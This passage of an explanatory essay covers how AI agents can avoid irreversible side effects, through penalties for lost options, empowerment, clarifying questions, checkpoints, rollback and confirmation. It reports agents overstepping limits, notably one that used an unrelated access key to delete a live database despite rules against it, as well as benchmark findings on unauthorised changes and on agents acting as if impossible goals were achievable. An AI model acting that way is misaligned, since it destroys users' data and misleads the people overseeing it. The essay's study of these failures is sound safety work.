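F(i) is the probability of task i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the task would take from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all the tasks are equally likely. In the vase grid, with γ close to 1, the robot finishes with an extra reward of almost β if the vase is intact and about 6/11 of β if it is broken. The difference is again about 5/11 of β, because in a deterministic world the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability when both use the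 same baseline.

All three methods deliberately change which policy is best, whereas potential-based shaping leaves it the same. They are also hard to scale up. The exact future-task calculation ran out of memory on a grid with three boxes and three coins. An agent that used a neural network to estimate those values still caused about one side effect per run there, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

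Later work keeps the idea but changes the calculation. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the present one. When the robot is asked to put block A in the red region, an ordinary planner first moves block F to the blue region, which the robot will need for the next task. The anticipatory planner moves F to the white region instead, at a small extra cost. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, mainly to catch deliberate sabotage. It replaces the Q-values with scores from weaker models.

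### Compared with what?

A penalty for lost options needs a baseline state to compare the present state with. Each of the three obvious baselines can cause bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent blocks changes made by others | It takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the result the user asked for | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back |
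| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent ignores delayed damage from its earlier actions | It leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for every lost option, even when something else caused the loss. A future-task reward without a baseline has the same fault, because once the diner eats the sushi, nobody can use it for a later task. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the learned version of this reward made the agent interfere with the sushi 0.64 times per run. When the reward counted only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing, the figure fell to 0.05.

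Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted removes this incentive, since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would have broken in that world, so after rescuing it, the agent is penalized until it puts the vase back. Similarly, an agent asked to stop a database from deleting old orders every night could switch off the deletion, collect its reward and then switch the deletion back on.

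The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing afterwards. Otherwise, it would get no penalty for dropping a vase from a tall building, because the vase is intact when the agent lets go and its fall is then part of the baseline. Even with the simulation, the agent in the door example has no reason to go back and close the door. It gets the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

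Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they returned to a baseline in which the agent had never acted. They had concluded that an agent should undo some of its own effects, such as the open door. To keep it from undoing the requested result, they suggest rewarding that result for as long as it lasts, so the agent would earn points for every step at which the vase is intact rather than once for rescuing it.

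Doing nothing isn't always a harmless default either. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash, so a penalty measured against doing nothing wouldn't count coffee spilled in the car. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the orders split between two systems.

### Increasing what people can do

A designer can reward an agent for giving the user more control, instead of limiting the damage the agent does. Empowerment measures this control as the highest possible mutual information between the user's actions and the resulting state, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the user can reach in a given number of steps.

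Suppose a person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid and can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. They can reach five squares, so their empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With a box on one side, they can reach four squares, and their empowerment falls to 2 bits. With boxes on all four sides, they can only stay put, and their empowerment is zero. An assistant that clears the boxes away helps the person without knowing where they want to go.

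Empowerment counts options without regard to which ones they are, so an agent can replace one option with another without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi. The vase breaks, but the number of reachable states may stay the same.

*AvE* (2020) describes the first successful test of such an assistant with real users. It did not outperform an assistant that knew the user's goal, but it can help where the goal is hard to infer. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They trained it on the longest continuation of human-written code that satisfied

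−log p(continuation) < η,

where p is the probability a language model gives the continuation and η is a fixed threshold. The assistant therefore writes the predictable parts and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a conventional one. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Stopping early would leave a choice such as the database format to the user. But programmers can delete any suggestion they dislike, so the study does not show whether the method prevents permanent losses.

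Giving one person more control can take it away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in random five-by-five grids. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

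| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment did less harm than goal inference when the assistant was powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowering assistant did harm in other ways, such as by standing on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

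These figures also depend on the choice of baseline. In some grids, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box. A random assistant would sometimes free them by accident, so leaving them there counts as disempowerment compared with that baseline, even though they would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward gave the bystander some control back in 52% of the 106 grids where they had lost it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user then reached significantly fewer goals, and there is no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

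### Choosing the database format

A general penalty for lost options works well in the database example if the open format takes only a few minutes longer to set up. Suppose the agent considers four equally likely later tasks: searching the orders, sharing them with a colleague, sending them to an accountant as a spreadsheet and moving them to another supplier. The open format allows all four, while the online service allows only the first two. The agent can tell that the open format is worth the extra few minutes without knowing which task will come up. For the same reason, it should keep the original files after importing them.

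The result depends on how the designer describes the possible futures. If the online service offers 50 colour schemes for its charts and each counts as a separate state, the service keeps more states reachable than the open format does. Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states far more than others, and suggest using human feedback to learn how to weight them. The agent can also just ask the user.

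Suppose the open format takes six hours longer, because the agent has to build the search function itself. Copying the orders out of the online service by hand would take 40 hours, and there is a 30% chance that the user will need them elsewhere. The expected extra work is:

- **Online service:** 0.3 × 40 = 12 hours.
- **Open format:** 6 hours.
- **Ask, then choose:** 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 hours, plus about 0.1 hours of the user's time.

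If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose the open format. Asking one question saves another four hours on average, because in 70% of cases the user doesn't need the slower open format. If the open format took only three minutes longer, asking would take more time than it could save. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a general method in which an agent weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. A question helps less if the user doesn't know what they will need, and the agent then has to keep options open.

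The agent should ask before it stores the first order. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave agents the missing information at different points in 84 underspecified tasks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway through.

### When the goal requires an irreversible step

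Some goals cannot be reached without giving up options. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however much the user wanted it, so they use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

If the penalty is too large, the agent never finishes. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer earn the auxiliary rewards. With λ above 1, the penalty for losing them exceeded the reward for reaching the goal, and the agent avoided the goal. In the hearing example, the right flight and room cost 600 dollars that the user can no longer spend on anything else. A penalty strong enough to protect every other use of the money would stop the agent from booking the trip.

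In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its task. They could find it by trial and error only because the grid reset after each attempt.

Sometimes losing options is the goal. Suppose a former customer asks the user to erase the customer's records, and the user passes the job to the agent. The user wants no copy to exist, so saving a backup first would defeat the goal, even though it would keep every later task possible and the records would be gone from the live database. No general penalty for losing options can distinguish this loss from damage, so the agent has to rely on the request itself, perhaps after confirming that it has the right customer.

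### Tests of language-model agents

No published test appears to give a language-model agent an incomplete goal and measure how many of the user's possible goals remain reachable after each action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on side effects in these agents has mostly evaluated finished systems rather than training agents to avoid such effects.

The nearest evidence concerns unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but two emails have that subject. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorised.

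The agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. On the 45 ambiguous tasks, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. That rate ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. On the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the stated goal included an unauthorised change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for coding agents that achieve the stated goal but also make an unauthorised change.

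Some unauthorised changes leave the user's options open. A user can delete a stray comment on an internal ticket but cannot take back an email to a customer. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected somebody outside the organisation, and such changes are probably harder to reverse.

Tests in which coding agents extend their own programs come closer to accounting for future tasks. *FeatureArc* (2026) uses successive versions of real software features. But the agent can usually rewrite its code, as it can in Orlanski and colleagues' problems, so the test mostly measures extra work rather than goals put out of reach.

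Agents also differ in how well they ask questions. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks. On a set of programming tasks, letting GPT-5.2 ask questions raised its success rate within three attempts by 22 percentage points to 91%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18% of its runs but gained the most per question.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask when necessary either asked every time or asked questions too vague to help. So they trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. By the second measure, "Will you ever need to move these orders to another program?" is a better question than "Do you have any other requirements?"

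A direct test could use the database example. The researchers would wait until the agent had chosen a format before revealing whether the user needs to export the orders. A program would then check whether exporting was still possible. As in the paired tests for goal loss, the researchers would also have to count needless questions and measure extra setup time.

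## Undo, confirmation and telling the user

An agent that can undo its actions has less need to keep its options open. If it has saved a checkpoint (a copy of the state it can return to), many actions that would have put the goal out of reach only delay it.

Wang's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Without checkpoints, the fast agent (p = 0.6, q = 0.03) completes 20 stages in 38% of its runs. Suppose it saves a checkpoint before every call and can undo nine out of ten goal losses. Each undone loss then counts as an empty call, so q falls to 0.003 and the success rate rises to 91%. If it can undo only half of the losses, the success rate is 61%.

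### What to save

A coding agent's checkpoint has to include the files, the state of its tools (such as databases, running programs and logins) and the agent's notes and history, all from the same moment. An agent that restores its files but keeps its notes may treat a bug as fixed even though the restore removed the fix.

However, restoring an agent to an earlier state must not erase its record of outside effects. Suppose the agent is restored to the point before it bought the 310-dollar ticket. Its notes again show 900 dollars and no flight, but the account still holds 590. It would then buy the evening flight for 420 dollars and find it can't pay for the room. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) therefore keep a ledger of the agent's attempts and their effects, stored where a restore can't change it.

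### Which checkpoint to use, and whether to continue

Restoring the newest checkpoint may not help. If the agent puts the goal out of reach without noticing, it may save several more checkpoints afterwards, and the goal can't be reached from any of them. It needs a checkpoint from before the lock-in point, which a system that keeps only the last few may already have overwritten.

Zhang and Liu give the example of an agent that is editing a document. It saves version A, which passes all checks, and later an experimental version B, which fails one. Then a tool fails. Starting over would repeat the work in A, while restoring the newest copy would bring back B. The agent should resume from A, provided that A's approval still applies and the next action is safe. Reading a file again is harmless, but retrying a payment that timed out could send the money twice. If no combination of saved state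 and next action meets these conditions, the agent should stop and ask for help.

To test this, Zhang and Liu had a language model write 20 faulty versions of short documents, each of which broke a requirement such as keeping a citation. A program that always restored the newest copy restored the faulty version all 20 times, while a program that also checked the approvals restored the good one all 20 times. The model then repaired each restored document, and all 40 final files passed. A benchmark that checks only the final file would miss this difference. The difference can matter in real work because the faulty version may contain other errors that no check covers.

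In a separate test with scripted tasks, having any usable checkpoint helped more in longer runs. When an eight-step task failed at the last step, an agent that started over needed 16 step attempts in total, while one that resumed from a checkpoint needed nine.

Zhang and Liu also tested whether their system would stop when it should. In some cases the approval had expired. In others, the saved state was fine, but it was unclear whether an earlier action had taken effect outside the system. The system made the right decision in all 36 runs. But they had supplied the rules and the facts, so the result shows that the program follows its rules, not that it can judge which saved state to trust.

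### How an agent asks to go back

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, let the agent itself request a return to an earlier state. Their system, RIR, works as follows:

1. The agent calls a rollback tool and gives a reason. The tool has no other input and changes nothing by itself.
2. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, decides whether to grant the request. It also reviews the run every four to eight steps, in case the agent has not noticed a problem.
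3. If the reviewer agrees, the system narrows down where the run went wrong and picks the latest checkpoint that no longer contains the obstacle.
4. Before restoring it, the system writes down what the abandoned attempt revealed.

These notes hold the task, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. They leave out the current state, because the restore has just changed it. In the hearing example, the notes would keep "the 310-dollar flight lands at 10:40" but not "the user has a ticket". They must also record the conditions under which an action failed. Otherwise, an agent that once tried a locked door without the key might never try it again.

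Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. With three models, its average success rates were 47.0%, 69.4% and 76.5%, or 3.1, 6.6 and 3.0 percentage points above the best of five other methods. On the science tasks, they tested parts of the system separately, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
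| Ordinary agent | 67.9% |
| Keeps lessons but never goes back | 70.5% |
| Goes back but keeps no lessons | 69.4% |
| Does both | 76.8% |

The full system went back less than once per task on average. The success rate was 73.4% when only the agent could start a review and 72.3% when reviews happened only on a schedule. Combining the agent's requests with reviews at fixed intervals gave 69.0%, lower than either did alone, so some of these differences may be chance.

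### Finding the way back without a checkpoint

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, and many of these programs offer no checkpoints. The agent has to find its own way back, for example by closing a window or resetting an option. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, measured how well five agents do this on Linux and Windows:

1. They recorded successful runs and kept those that succeeded again in three exact replays.
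2. They replayed each run up to some point and then had the agent take one or more steps in the wrong direction.
3. They gave the agent a limited number of steps to return to where it had been.
4. They replayed the rest of the original run from there.

The return counted as successful if the replay completed the task and the restored screen matched the original almost exactly. The replay can expose changes that a screenshot misses, such as an altered configuration file.

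The second and third columns of the table show how often agents on Linux went back without being told to. The last two columns come from a separate test on complete tasks, in which another model watched for errors and told the agent which state to return to.

| Agent | Went back within 2 steps | Went back within 10 steps | Completed tasks, no recovery | Completed tasks, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
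| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

An agent that corrected its error and carried on by another route would count as a failure, because it never returned to the earlier state. The low rates therefore do not mean that the agents could no longer finish the task. Three of the agents did worse with ten steps than with two, possibly because they had more time to take another route.

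When Bang and colleagues told the agents to go back and showed them the target screen, the success rate rose by an average of 17.9 percentage points. UI-TARS and EvoCUA, which were trained specifically for computer use, improved the least. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakened these models' ability to go back.

On complete tasks, recovery helped the two agents that were better at it and harmed the two that were worse. But these differences are based on two runs each and are similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. A failed return can do harm because the agent continues as if it had succeeded. In one example, an agent resumed with the pointer on an alignment button and clicked it without first selecting the text.

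### What no restore brings back

A checkpoint can restore only what the system controls. The recipient of an email keeps it, a payment comes back only if the other side agrees, and strangers may have copied data that was public for a minute. The agent can send a correction, request a refund or ask a website to take the data down, but all of these depend on someone else and take time. Time is the hardest limit, because the goal is still out of reach if the agent restores every file an hour after the deadline.

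An agent that does not notice the loss will not ask to go back either. In 38.5% of runs in Rahman and colleagues' study, the agent never detected its first mistake. If the fast agent missed the same share of its goal losses and could undo all the others, it would succeed in 68% of runs.

### Two deleted databases

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of his online course platform while a coding agent was cleaning up. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in his newsletter alexeyondata. He was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using the agent Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to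 create duplicates.

Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates and meanwhile copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and he did not notice. When it could not finish deleting the duplicates one by one, it said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead. But the old state file listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and all the backups he could see.

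AWS found a backup that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored the data, including one table with 1.9 million rows, 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but Grigorev mainly blames himself for letting the agent run such commands.

Two months later, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account about 30 hours after the deletion (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a login mismatch. To fix this, it decided to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held the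 live database and its backups, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct those records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) and an update from Crane that Tom's Hardware quotes.

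In both cases, R for keeping the data was still 1 after the deletion, because the provider had a copy. Neither the agent nor the user could see this copy, so for hours the user had to plan as if the data might be gone. The recovery also came too late for the rental firms' Saturday customers.

### Asking before an irreversible step

Many systems ask the user to confirm an irreversible action before taking it. If each confirmation takes 30 seconds, an agent that asks before every one of 200 actions takes up 100 minutes of the user's time, while one that asks only before the five irreversible actions takes up two and a half minutes.

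Whether a question is worthwhile also depends on how carefully the user reads it. Suppose one irreversible action in 500 would destroy something that takes 20 hours to rebuild. If the user catches half of these mistakes, each question saves an average of 72 seconds, which is more than the 30 seconds it takes. If the user has got used to clicking "yes" and catches only one in ten, each question saves about 14 seconds and is no longer worth asking. Asking too often can therefore make even the important questions useless, because the user stops reading them carefully.

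Even a careful user may not be able to tell which later options an action rules out. "Buy this non-refundable ticket for 310 dollars?" describes the purchase correctly but omits that it puts the hearing out of reach. Grigorev knew which command he was allowing, but not which systems it would delete, because that depended on a file the agent had replaced.

A useful question therefore has to list the consequences. An agent cannot list consequences it has overlooked, so the list should come from another program where possible. Terraform can produce a plan of what it will create and delete, and Grigorev now reads this plan and runs the commands himself. For the ticket, a simple program could check whether the remaining money covers the other bookings.

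The system that carries out the action should also enforce the confirmation. PocketOS had given its agent written rules against destructive commands, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. Crane argues that such rules are only advice, and that the hosting company should require an approval the agent cannot give itself. He suggests asking someone to type the volume's name, among other things, but that would not be enough because the agent could type the name itself. A message to the user's phone would be safer, as long as the agent can't access the phone.

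Keys with limited access would also have helped. PocketOS had created its key to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower keys but concedes that it had not made the choice clear.

Delaying a deletion can protect the user without the agent having to ask for confirmation. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the interface that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. The user now only has to notice the damage within two days, rather than foresee it. A missing database is easy to notice in that time, but a file that somebody opens once a year could be permanently gone before anyone looks for it.

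Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, so the same command cannot delete them too. Every night, a program also builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. Without a test like this, nobody knows whether a checkpoint works until they need it.

### Saying that the goal is lost

Once an agent finds that it can't reach the goal, it should stop and tell the user. Ordering a taxi for the late flight would only waste more money, and the user may be able to do what the agent can't. Grigorev could call AWS, and the traveller in the hearing example could add 10 dollars to the budget. The traveller would have to do so before sales for the evening flight close at 17:00, so the agent may save the trip if it reports the problem at 16:30, but not at 17:30. Apollo, the driving system that could not change lanes, did not give its driver a chance to intervene.

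In 2025, language models were bad at reporting that a task was impossible. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) stopped agents when the available information showed that the task couldn't be done, for example because a form lacked the field the user wanted filled in, and asked each model for its next action. A model could report the problem, keep searching without result, or act as if the missing field existed. Another language model sorted the answers and agreed with human judges about 76% of the time.

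| Model | Acted as if the goal were achievable |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model (some cases missing) | 35% |

Only some of the remaining answers were honest reports. If a fruitless search earned half the credit of a report, as seems likely from the scoring, GPT-4o reported the problem in only about 8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 12%. All these models are now old. The goals were also impossible from the start, so the test does not show whether an agent would admit that it had put a goal out of reach.

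Agents can also give up too soon. Yu and colleagues instruct their system's reviewer to let the agent continue if the agent calls a task impossible without evidence, because a failed search shows only that the target was not in the places searched. Bang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it could declare a task infeasible at any time, for reasons such as missing programs or permissions. An agent can avoid both errors by naming the specific obstacle so that the user can check it.

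In the hearing example, the agent should tell the user that the ticket it bought lands at 10:40, that 590 dollars remain, and that the right flight and a room together cost 600. It should ask for another 10 dollars before 17:00. It should also offer the nearest alternative within the budget, which is to buy the evening flight for 420 dollars and leave the user 170 to find a bed, perhaps with a friend. The agent should not buy that flight before the user answers. If the user has nowhere to sleep and would rather ask the court for a later date, the purchase would use up money they might need for the new trip.
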